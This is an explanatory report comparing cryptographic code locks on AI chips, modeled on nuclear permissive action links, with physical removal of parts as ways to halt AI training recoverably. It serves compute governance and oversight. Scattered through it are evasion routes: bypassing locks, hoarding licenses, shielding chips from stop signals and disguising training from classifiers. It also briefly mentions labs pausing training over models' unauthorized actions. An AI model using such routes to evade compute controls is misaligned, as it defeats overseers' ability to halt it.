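# Keeping AI chips switched off: code locks modeled on nuclear permissive action links compared with physical removal of parts

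## What it means to switch AI hardware off but keep it recoverable

Companies train large AI models on clusters of specialized chips in data centers. A government or company that wants to pause this training without giving up the machines can disable them in two broad ways. It can equip each chip to work only after receiving a valid cryptographic code, roughly as the United States does with nuclear weapons. Or it can remove parts from the machines and store them elsewhere, roughly as some arms-control proposals would do with missile warheads. Either way, someone can bring the hardware back into service later, and they might do so without authorization.

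### The hardware

The basic unit is the accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100. A server commonly holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. The servers sit in racks, and a cooling system removes their heat. A fast network connects them because the accelerators in a training run constantly exchange intermediate results. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

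The running example is an invented but realistically sized site with 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight, all of them halted. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, price 16 H100s at roughly $500,000. At that price, the site's accelerators would be worth about $3 billion.

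### Why disable it and not destroy it

Three billion dollars is one reason to keep the hardware recoverable. Another is that most people who propose halts expect them to end. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list "reversibility once safety is assured" among the things the design of a halt must consider. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, also from MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a ban on superintelligence development, and the ban could last decades. It would keep today's AI services running, so inspectors would locate the chips, gather them in monitored facilities and watch how their owners use them. The halt is shorter in Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan (2026) describes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the two countries pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.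 A government that expects to restart will want its hardware back, and would presumably be less willing to agree to a halt if it had to scrap the hardware first.

Recoverable halts are a current issue. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, though it does not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models.

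Keeping the hardware also carries a risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff, meaning a rapid climb in AI capability, once the agreement ends. In the scenario the paper models, however, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard of catastrophe overall. The pause adds 0.028 while the lab waits but subtracts 0.201 afterward, because the lab resumes with more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. That result could reverse if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, which nobody has measured.

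Idle chips also lose value over time. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months during a pause, or grows about a thousandfold over five years. If chip production continued at that rate, a site switched off in 2035 would hold a tiny fraction of the world's compute by 2040. Recoverability therefore matters most in pauses that last months or a couple of years, or in longer ones that also stop chip production.

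### Locks, missing parts and the time to restart

A code lock is any mechanism that keeps an accelerator from working until it receives a valid license, which is a cryptographically signed message that lets a particular chip do a stated amount of work. The key holders are the people or bodies whose cryptographic keys are used to issue a license, and the quorum is the minimum number of them who must act together. A code lock can work without anyone sending an "off" signal. In the design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, circuits throughout the chip enable its essential logic only if they have recently received authorization.

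Physical removal means taking parts that a training cluster needs out of the machines and storing them separately. The parts may be the accelerators themselves or something the accelerators cannot run without. Unplugging equipment is a weaker measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions stacking the AI chips on a table as one way to show that they are not running, but the operator (the company or agency that runs the data center) could reinstall them. A stronger form of removal requires storage that the operator cannot open at will.

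Re-enablement time runs from the decision to restart until a stated share of the hardware works again. The share matters more than one might expect. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). Suppose that each accelerator at the example site manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Then:

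| Accelerators restarted | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (the whole site) | about 7 hours |
| 1,000 (1% of the site) | about 29 days |
| 16 (two servers) | about 5 years |

Sixteen is also the most H100-class chips that the draft agreement lets anyone keep together outside a monitored facility. A method that keeps 99% of the site switched off can therefore still leave inspectors with a problem that becomes serious within a month.

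Breakout means restarting halted hardware in breach of an agreement, before others can respond. The term comes from nuclear nonproliferation, where "breakout time" is the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon (Sastry et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). In Gan's model of a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind, voluntary cooperation cannot be sustained once the time left to respond to a secret advance drops below 6.9 months. That window starts at 12 months and shrinks as compute grows, falling below 6.9 months in month 19 and reaching 5.7 months by month 24.

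These numbers come from an illustrative calibration, and the paused countries in the model keep their clusters running on safety research and customer service. The numbers still give a rough sense of how much a delay would help. If a cheating state first needed five weeks to get its hardware working, and the other side noticed on the first day, that delay would roughly make up the shortfall at month 24.

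An authorized restart should be quick and an unauthorized one slow. With a code lock, the honest owner waits for a quorum to sign, while a cheat has to steal keys or defeat the lock, and the scheme's security depends entirely on how much longer the cheat takes. With physical removal, both have to bring back the same parts and reinstall them, so the difference in time depends on who guards the stored parts.

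### The precedent of de-alerting

The same conflict came up in the debate over de-alerting nuclear missiles. De-alerting is a reversible change to a nuclear weapon system that lengthens the time needed to launch, for example by taking the warheads off. In *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a Sandia National Laboratories study largely finished in 1998, Karas (2001) distinguishes it from deactivation, the first step toward eliminating a weapon. The technical steps can be identical, but de-alerting treats "re-alerting" as a legitimate option. Opponents feared that in a crisis both sides would race to put their weapons back on alert. Karas tested the proposals against criteria such as verifiability, expense and whether the two sides could re-alert equally fast. He found none that convincingly satisfied them, though several looked promising for weapons already due for elimination.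 A halted data center whose owner expects it back is more like a de-alerted missile that is not due for elimination, which was the harder case.

### Three adversaries

How well a lock or an empty socket works depends on who is trying to get round it.

A thief or smuggler wants chips to use or sell somewhere else. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers of AI chips have already reached countries under US export controls. Much of the work on locks is aimed at this adversary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, proposes chips that lock themselves when they detect tampering and need periodic authorization to keep working. A thief can take a stolen accelerator to a workshop and attack it at leisure, but has no license for it and probably no data center as large as the one it came from. Physical removal may help a thief, since accelerators in a warehouse are already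 out of their servers and packed for transport.

An operator acting against its own government, by contrast, has the building, the power supply, trained staff and perhaps a shelf of spare parts, and it could restart at full scale without moving anything. But it has little time, because officials can cut the electricity or send the police once they notice. Delaying the restart by a few days might therefore be enough.

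The hardest opponent is a host state, the state where the hardware is located, that decides to break an agreement. It may have its own chip laboratories and intelligence services. It can expel inspectors, seize parts stored inside its borders and put pressure on any key holder who lives there, and no outside police force can stop it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes adding operating licenses to current chips through firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", although cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help. A lock that stops smugglers could therefore fail completely against a state, and so could a warehouse of removed parts if it is on that state's territory.

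### Four tests

This report compares the methods on four tests. The first, tampering, covers how much skill, money and time it takes to defeat a lock or get around a missing part, and whether the work must be repeated for every machine. At the example site, an attack that takes an engineer one day per accelerator would occupy 500 engineers for 200 days, while an attack that spreads as a software update might take an afternoon.

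The second is speed, both in stopping the hardware and in re-enabling it. The third is the risk that insiders, such as key holders, technicians and storage guards, could restart the machines without breaking anything. The fourth is verification, meaning how an outsider could confirm that the hardware is still off. A code lock might offer attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity and state, while physical removal lets an inspector count parts. Whether governments and chip makers would accept either method depends a good deal on these points.

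### Where the nuclear analogy comes from

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chip controls to nuclear weapon locks when discussing "multiparty control" as a way to prevent risky training runs. Chips would begin processing a workload only after several parties had all cryptographically signed it. As a precedent, they cite permissive action links (PALs), devices that prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a monitoring agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and an agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would bar states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

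Sastry and colleagues called enforcement built into chips "highly speculative", with its feasibility and robustness unproven. They warned that a veto over training runs could diffuse power or could concentrate a great deal of it in each party that holds one. They were considering approval for individual training runs. Keeping a whole site switched off is simpler in that nobody has to judge what a workload is for, but harder in that an adversary may have years alone with the idle chips.

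No published work seems to make the full comparison between code locks and physical removal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes close, listing firmware licenses and unplugging chips or servers as separate options, but it does not compare them. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of a wider set of measures. They saw no technological hurdles to data-center controls, but put mechanisms built into the chips in their lowest class, for measures that lack even functional prototypes. The nuclear precedent does not settle the question either, because the United States fits PALs to weapons it owns and guards itself, whereas a lock on AI chips may have to hold against the state that has them.

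## How permissive action links work and whom they were built to stop

The United States developed permissive action links (PALs) in the early 1960s because it had lost practical control of nuclear weapons it owned. It kept these weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. US law required them to stay in American custody until fighting broke out, but allied crews flew many of the aircraft and ran some of the missile sites. In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, went to see how the arrangement worked.

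Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected more than fifteen installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. In a 1961 letter to President Kennedy, the committee called the custody system "fictional". The best-known story from the trip concerns an airfield in Germany or Turkey (the accounts are hazy). A foreign pilot sat in the cockpit of an aircraft loaded with working nuclear bombs and ready for takeoff, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot took off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had come as scientific adviser, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

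Chet Holifield, who led the trip, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that he worried somebody might seize the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". Some host governments were unstable or, in his view, open to Communist infiltration. He wanted Americans to hold a master control.

According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, engineers at Sandia had shown Agnew a switch inside the weapon case that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside. Don Wilkes had invented it to prevent accidents. A missile warhead can detect that it has been launched, but a nuclear demolition charge is not launched, so Wilkes designed the switch to require an artificial signal instead. After the trip, Agnew realized that the same switch could keep a bomb useless until someone in authority supplied the right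 numbers. In January 1961, a memo from him setting out a design reached the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the weapons.

### Kennedy's order

Three government committees studied the idea in 1961 and early 1962. Some of their studies recommended no hardware, on the view that guards and procedures were enough. The military also insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, according to Stevens, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia and pieced this part of the history together from documents and colleagues.

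On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had written the supporting analysis, which lists four things such a lock might do, from easiest to hardest:

- stop an individual psychotic
- meet the legal and political requirements for US control
- stop American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority during high tension or combat
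- make the weapons unusable if an organized group or a foreign power seized them by force

Wiesner thought existing measures at least partly dealt with the lone psychotic. The equipment of 1962 could not counter the threat of seizure, because a lock could do so only if the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had yet developed such a mechanism. He expected the available hardware to give "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and to deter troops holding the weapons in a crisis.

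He offered Kennedy five programs. The smallest covered Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would cost $2.9 million. The largest covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO, whether held by American or allied forces, including those for carrier aircraft in European waters. It would cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority.

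The program also used physical removal of parts. Aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with this lock, so technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over a socket that needed an arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes built to destroy their contents.

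Holifield's committee, which had asked for locks, thought Kennedy had gone too far by putting them on weapons wholly in American custody. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed. In a nuclear war, an explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes, or communications might fail, and American units would then be "disarmed in effect" by their own equipment. Wiesner had tried to meet this objection by arguing that a commander who can receive an order to fire can receive a number along with it, and that in an emergency officials could give the number to the American custodian on the spot.

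Bellovin, a Columbia University computer scientist who has spent years studying PALs from open sources, writes in his post *When your security is too secure* (2025) that senior generals also resented the order. They thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took the order as a slight on their loyalty. By his account, they eventually accepted the locks because the Soviets could not use any locked weapons they captured, so the weapons could be placed closer to the front.

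### How the lock works

Stevens defines use control, the field that includes PALs, as preventing unauthorized use "given that access to the weapons has been gained". Use control therefore has to work after the fences and guards have failed and someone with tools has reached the bomb.

The lock depends on how an implosion bomb fires. While the weapon is arming, electricity charges a bank of capacitors. The capacitors then discharge into detonators, which set off a shell of explosive around the nuclear core. If the capacitors never charge, the detonators cannot fire in the intended way.

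Agnew's memo therefore proposed a coded receiver deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a connector on the outside. The receiver's output switch held the critical arming circuits open and closed them only when the right signal arrived. Breaking the circuit at the detonators would have been clumsier. The Mk-5, an early bomb, fired its explosive at 92 points, so it would have needed 92 switches, and someone could still have charged the capacitors without the code.

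An attacker can pick a lock like this or bypass it. The simplest way to pick it is to guess the code. At ten seconds a try, a person could work through every four-digit code in about 28 hours. Later PALs allow only a limited number of tries before they lock up or disable the weapon. If a six-digit lock allowed ten tries, a guesser would have one chance in 100,000 of finding the code.

The first switch was noisy, and Sandia's engineers suspected that the sounds might reveal the code. They sent a prototype to a National Security Agency (NSA) facility, where specialists spent about two weeks trying to pick it and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, kept experimenting and found a way to pick it. Sandia later made a practice of assigning people to attack its own designs, which it called "blackhatting", and hired two outside firms to help between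 1963 and 1965.

Preventing bypass was harder. Early PALs were attached to the weapon's ordinary circuits, and designers realized that someone could wire around them fairly easily. So they buried the lock where an attacker would have to dismantle the bomb to reach it, and disguised some switches so that their function was unclear without the manual. More recent designs wrap the PAL or the entire weapon in a protective skin that detects intrusion. Cutting through the skin damages the weapon so that it cannot detonate. The skin reportedly also detects X-rays, which an attacker might use to look inside.

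In the most advanced models, entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until it goes back to the factory for reassembly. The United States could accept having to send weapons back because it owned the factory.

### From three digits to twelve

The earliest PALs were mechanical combination locks with three-digit codes. Later ones used four digits so that two people could each know half the code. The electrical PALs that followed are categorized by letter, though the open literature lists no category E.

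| Category | Code length | Wrong codes | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 digits | No limit reported | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugged in a portable unit on the ground |
| B | 4 digits | Limited tries on later models | For bombs; a crew could operate it from the cockpit, check the code, relock the weapon or change the code |
| C | 6 digits | Disables the weapon | Missing from most accounts; possibly a late version of B |
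| D | 6 digits | Disables the weapon | Accepts several codes, so that one message can unlock a group of weapons; other codes are for training, disarming or disabling |
| F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon | Similar to D, with electronics in place of at least some of the mechanical parts |

Even a twelve-digit code is short by the standards of modern cryptography. It has a trillion possible values, which a computer could search quickly if it had some way of checking each guess. A PAL is secure because an attacker can check guesses only on the weapon itself, a few at a time. A four-digit PIN protects a bank card in the same way. A license for an AI chip would not depend on limiting guesses, because nobody could realistically forge its signature by guessing.

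Bellovin (2004) points out in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* that PAL codes are too short for any known public-key system, the kind of cryptography behind digital signatures. Engineers built a public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the military never deployed it.

Better PAL models spread slowly. When Sandia began work on advanced use control in 1963, it had no performance specification, because nobody had settled which threats to design against or how a weapon should respond to them. Stevens records that the advanced development projects were finished in 1965 but had no customer yet. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and in 1981 half of all PALs were mechanical combination locks.

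### What is documented and what is guesswork

Declassified papers and the accounts of former officials support most of the description above: the 1961 proposal to interrupt the arming circuits, the code lengths, the limited tries, and the disablement. The government still classifies how current PALs do these things. Bellovin, who has never held a clearance, did long research in libraries and filed several freedom-of-information requests, but admitted that he still knew nothing definite about their inner workings.

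His preferred guess in 2004 was that the first PALs used rotors, like those in Second World War cipher machines, to connect or break the high-voltage path to the detonators. Newer ones might use a microprocessor to control the switches. Agnew's memo is broadly consistent with this, but it places the break one step earlier, where the capacitors charge.

Bellovin also considered a stronger design, in which the weapon stores the timing of its detonation sequence in encrypted form and the PAL code is the key. A thief who bypassed the lock would then have a bomb with no usable firing instructions. But modern weapons set off their explosive at just two points, so there may be too few timings to be worth hiding. Encrypting the timing of other components might reduce the yield without reliably preventing a nuclear explosion. No published evidence shows that any PAL works this way.

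The general rule he drew from this is to find the one path that every use of the weapon must take and block it. The rule does not depend on his guesses about rotors or timing, and it carries over well to computing hardware. The value of a chip lock depends on whether an accelerator has such a path and whether an engineer could build another one around it.

The boldest claim for PALs concerns categories D and F. Peter Stein and Feaver (1987) reported in their history, *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a belief that someone could have the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical skill of a national laboratory, and still fail to detonate it without the code.

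That claim may be true, but Stein and Feaver presented it as what people currently believed, and nobody has published a test. In 1976, Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress only that PALs reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation. The stronger claim also covers only the weapon as built. A national laboratory could presumably make a different bomb from a captured warhead's plutonium.

### Missiles, bombers and submarines

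Two kinds of coded device can stand between a crew and a nuclear launch, and people often call both "PALs." A true PAL is in or on the weapon and prevents it from arming. A coded switch system is part of the bomber or missile and prevents the crew from releasing or launching a weapon that may already be unlocked. A B-1 bomber on alert took off with the PALs in its bombs unlocked, but its crew still needed an authorization code to use the bombs. War on the Rocks, a defense-policy site, similarly describes PALs as an early barrier meant to protect weapons in transit and storage.

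The 1962 order was meant to guard against host countries and against Warsaw Pact forces that might overrun bases, while the coded switches on missiles in the United States were meant to stop the American launch crews. A two-person rule already required crews to turn two keys, several meters apart, within seconds of each other. But from what Bellovin has read, launch officers kept discovering that one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string.

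Codes also came late to Minuteman, the main US land-based missile. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the Department of Defense put off a decision on PAL devices for the missile until a feasibility report was ready. Strategic missiles and bombers had coded switches by about 1977, though people still dispute whether the Minuteman code had been eight zeros until then.

The Navy went without PALs for longer. Nobody was likely to capture a missile submarine, no foreign unit had custody of its weapons, and a launch already required several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew. Sending codes to a submerged submarine would also have been slow. Extremely low frequency radio, which can reach one, carries about one bit a minute, so a twelve-digit code would take some 40 minutes to send and a modern 512-bit digital signature more than eight hours. The Navy did activate PALs on some weapons,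 such as nuclear depth charges, when it brought them ashore, but its submarine missiles received a use control system only in the 1990s.

The United States generally added locks where people it did not fully trust had physical control of a weapon, and was slow to add them where it trusted the people in charge or could not reliably send them a code.

### The owner and the custodian

In all of these cases the US government owned the weapon, and the lock protected the government from whoever had custody, whether an allied squadron, a launch crew or a thief. The government chose the design, paid for it, had its own engineers try to defeat the lock, and kept the codes. It had every reason to want the lock to work. In 1971 it offered the technology to Moscow to help the Soviets control their own weapons, but they declined.

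Some uses of a code lock on AI hardware have the same structure. If a government or chip maker holds the codes and a data-center operator has the chips, the operator is in roughly the same position as the pilot on the runway. So is a smuggler. In both cases, the codes stay with someone who wants the chips to remain locked, and the person with the hardware is short of time, skill, or both.

An agreement between states is different, because the lock may have to restrain the owner. A host state that decides to break a halt already has its accelerators. Wiesner put forcible seizure by a foreign power at the top of his scale of difficulty, and even that power would have been working with captured equipment, probably in the middle of a war. The host state would have years to work undisturbed, and if it had designed the chips, it would also have the drawings. The nearest nuclear parallel is Ukraine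 after 1991, which had warheads on its territory while the codes were in Russia.

The number of devices also matters. If a PAL disables the bomb after a failed attempt, an attacker with one bomb loses its only weapon. A state with 100,000 halted accelerators could ruin 1,000 of them, or 1% of its stock, while learning how to open the rest. But one successful bypass of a PAL can mean a nuclear explosion, whereas a handful of working accelerators would need years for a large training run. A chip lock can therefore fail now and then without disaster, provided that each bypass requires about as many resources as the last.

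Lemnitzer's objection would also be stronger between rivals. He feared that the loss of a headquarters might accidentally disarm American troops. A state whose accelerators needed a foreign signature would also have to worry that its rival might refuse to sign when the halt was supposed to end.

The record of PALs offers little evidence that a code lock would work against its owner, since PALs were never meant to do that, but it doesn't show that one would fail either. The closest thing to a trial involved the first Sandia switch. NSA specialists gave up on it after two weeks, and a man from the division that had built it found the way in. Stevens concluded that an attacker's deep knowledge of the technology might matter more than independence from the designers, and a state that makes its own chips would have plenty of people with that knowledge.

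## The case for locking AI chips with codes

A code lock's main attraction is that it travels with the chip. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. At the time, no widely deployed technology could stop an unauthorized person from using an AI chip after export, and the paper presents the US government's blanket bans as reflecting that gap.

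If those chips had needed fresh permission every few days, the smuggler would have had to keep lying to a licensing office to keep them running. Once officials became suspicious, they could have stopped granting permission without knowing where the chips were. Physical removal doesn't allow this, because someone has to find a machine before taking parts out of it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, and six of them include locks of this kind, in the form of kill switches, licenses delivered through firmware, or both. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, has published detailed designs for two such locks. Existing chips could receive the first as an update, while chip makers would have to build the second into new ones.

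### A license that runs out

In January 2024, the same think tank and the RAND Corporation each proposed a code lock called "offline licensing", with a regulator issuing the licenses. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version he could. His license is a small file with three entries: the identity number of one chip, a number for the license itself, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The key holders sign the file with their private key. The chip then goes through these steps:

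1. It starts up and checks that the chip maker signed its firmware. Without this check, the owner could load firmware that had no lock.
2. It looks in its permanent memory for an unused license. The identity number must match its own, the license number must be higher than any it has used before, and the signature must match a public key stored in the firmware.
3. If it finds no such license, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
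4. If it finds one, it records the license number as used, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally.
5. It subtracts from the meter as the clock ticks. At zero it halts and goes back to step 2.

The identity number stops an owner from copying one license to thousands of chips, and the rising license numbers stop a license from working twice. The lock is "offline" because the chip does all of this by itself. The owner of a site with no internet connection could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator from somewhere else and carry the licenses in.

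Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because they correspond closely to time in use, which is easy to write rules about. His sample license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

Counting cycles also avoids the need for a clock that the owner cannot set back, which a license with an expiry date would require. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for a more ambitious lock. The drawback of counting cycles is that unused licenses never expire, so an operator who saw a halt coming could save them up and use them after it began. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licenses, the key holders could require attestation that the chip has used the ones it already had.

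Designs differ in what the chip does at zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND version in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. That might be a reasonable penalty for a smuggler, but it would be a poor way to halt a large site. At 1%, the example site's 100,000 accelerators would together do the work of 1,000, enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit in about a month. A lock meant to halt a site should probably stop the chip completely.

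Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six. He thought the job was probably simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because those had to distinguish one kind of work from another. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions signed firmware and rollback protection, which prevents owners from reinstalling older firmware. Petrie inferred that the chip already has the main security features his lock needs.

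One of those features, memory that the chip's owner cannot rewrite, may be in short supply. The chip needs it to record which licenses it has used. The best candidate is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, and Petrie guessed that tens or hundreds might be free. If 100 are free and each license burns one, the chip could receive a new license only every 18 days on average over five years. The whole example site can reach the treaty limit in about seven hours, so one round of 18-day licenses would last long enough for about 60 forbidden training runs.

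To avoid this, Petrie proposed that the chip send the key holders a request containing a new random number each time it starts, and that they sign the request. The chip would then have no list of old licenses to protect, because a license signed for one random number would not work with a later one. His later design uses the same method.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker has to defeat only one mechanism to break a firmware lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, from September 2025, instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Each block is a complete lock that works independently of the others.

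A block first generates a random number, called a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the key holders. If they approve, they sign a license valid only for that nonce, and the owner feeds the license into the chip. The block checks the signature against a public key that is part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and when it reaches zero, the block stops the circuitry it controls.

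That piece can be very simple, as long as the chip cannot work without it. One example in the paper is a switch that reads the first digit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. If such a switch stops working, data no longer arrives where it should and the whole computation goes wrong. An attacker who defeated half of the blocks would still have a useless chip. The paper argues that this design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

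Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, by the paper's rounded-up estimate. Most of them are in the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors. The random number generator can add as few as 70. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The blocks might still make the chip harder to lay out, and a faulty one could shut out a legitimate user.

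Nonces must not repeat, or an owner could reuse an old license. The paper's example is a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, with every block licensed twice a day for five years. That is about 3.7 trillion licenses (the paper gives 36 trillion, apparently an arithmetic slip). A 128-bit nonce has so many possible values that the chance of a new one matching any used in those licenses is about one in 10^26.

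The paper also suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that one flaw would not defeat them all. One variant uses no cryptography. The block and the key holders share a secret of 10,000 random bits, and each license has to reproduce 50 bits that the block chooses. After 100 licenses, at most half of the secret would have been revealed. Like a PAL, this variant depends on limiting guesses. The block would accept only one a second, so faking the next license would take about a year.

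### Why the chip starts locked and needs no "off" signal

Every block's allowance resets to zero when the power comes on, so the block does not have to store its balance through a power cut. Storing it would require permanent memory that the owner could not tamper with, which the firmware design may lack.

If a chip locks whenever it loses power, a stolen chip arrives locked, because a thief has to unplug it to carry it away. This would also help officials enforce a halt, since cutting the power to a data center would lock every accelerator in it, including those that had received a license an hour earlier.

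The drawback is that an honest operator needs new licenses after every power failure. At the example site, with 10,000 blocks in each of 100,000 accelerators, a restart would require a billion nonces and a billion signed replies. The nonces alone would total about 16 gigabytes, a modest amount of data, but operators who isolate their networks to protect secrets may not like sending it out.

A lock that waited for a command to stop the chip would be much weaker. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the command, for example by putting the chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. A chip with security blocks needs new messages to keep running, so an owner who cuts off communication can use only the remaining allowance. These chips therefore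 relock themselves, unlike a PAL, which stays unlocked until someone relocks it.

Chips might also stop when nobody wants them to. A network failure could cause this, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried drives as a backup. Losing every copy of the signing keys would be far worse, because nobody could unlock the chips again and a halt that was meant to be reversible would become permanent. The paper recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places.

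### What the key holders gain

With a code lock, the key holders can halt the accelerators by no longer signing authorizations. The accelerators stay in their racks, connected and cooled, until someone signs again, so nobody has to open 12,500 servers or move the chips to a secure warehouse.

Key holders could also ration computing work. During a halt that leaves existing AI services running, they might license 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators for a week at a time. At the rate assumed for the example site, these would perform at most 2.4 × 10^23 operations in that week, about a quarter of the draft treaty's limit. An inspector could then be sure that no training run had exceeded the limit within that week, even without knowing what the chips were doing.

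The guarantee is weaker over a longer period. The operator could save a half-trained model at the end of one week, continue training it under the next week's license, and pass the limit early in the fifth week. A license measures how much work a chip does, but not whether that work continues an earlier training run.

### Can a lock tell one job from another?

Petrie's designs do not separate harmless computing from dangerous training, since a week of clock cycles can be used either to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Some advocates claim that code locks could permit one and forbid the other on the same chips, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves licenses for particular models or approved workloads to future work.

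A license could be somewhat more selective if it metered something other than time. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities it could limit, including arithmetic operations, transfers to memory and traffic between chips. Limiting traffic between chips could make big training runs impractical without affecting small jobs. However, the same limit would also slow down a large model that serves customers if it runs across many chips.

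The most ambitious proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, commissioned the main reports on it. In the version Petrie and colleagues describe, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can apply rules about the content of the work because all data and instructions pass through it on their way in or out.

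A guarantee processor beside each chip could enforce a rule that no model may use more than 10^24 FLOP in training. Before an intermediate result leaves the chip, the processor counts the operations behind it and attaches a signed receipt. The next processor adds its own count, so if chips A, B and C contribute X, Y and Z operations, the final receipt shows X + Y + Z. A processor blocks any step that would take the total over the limit. Because the receipts follow the model, saving it and resuming training later would not reset the count. The designers still have to prevent double counting and stop people from disguising earlier computation as training data.

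Firmware updates, which a group of governments might have to sign, could change the rules. To make sure owners install the updates, the guarantee processor could block any chip that had gone, say, three months without one. A chip whose license had lapsed might be limited to a few uses, such as work in small clusters, instead of shutting down.

Any such processor is limited in what it can check. If someone uses a model to look for weaknesses in a computer system, the chips cannot detect whether that person plans to repair or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues admit that the proposal rests partly on a hope that researchers will learn to describe the difference between acceptable and unacceptable uses in technical terms.

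A ban on large training runs is an easier case, because training usually looks different from serving customers. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Training and serving customers also overlap, because reinforcement learning, a common training method, can involve a model generating huge numbers of answers.

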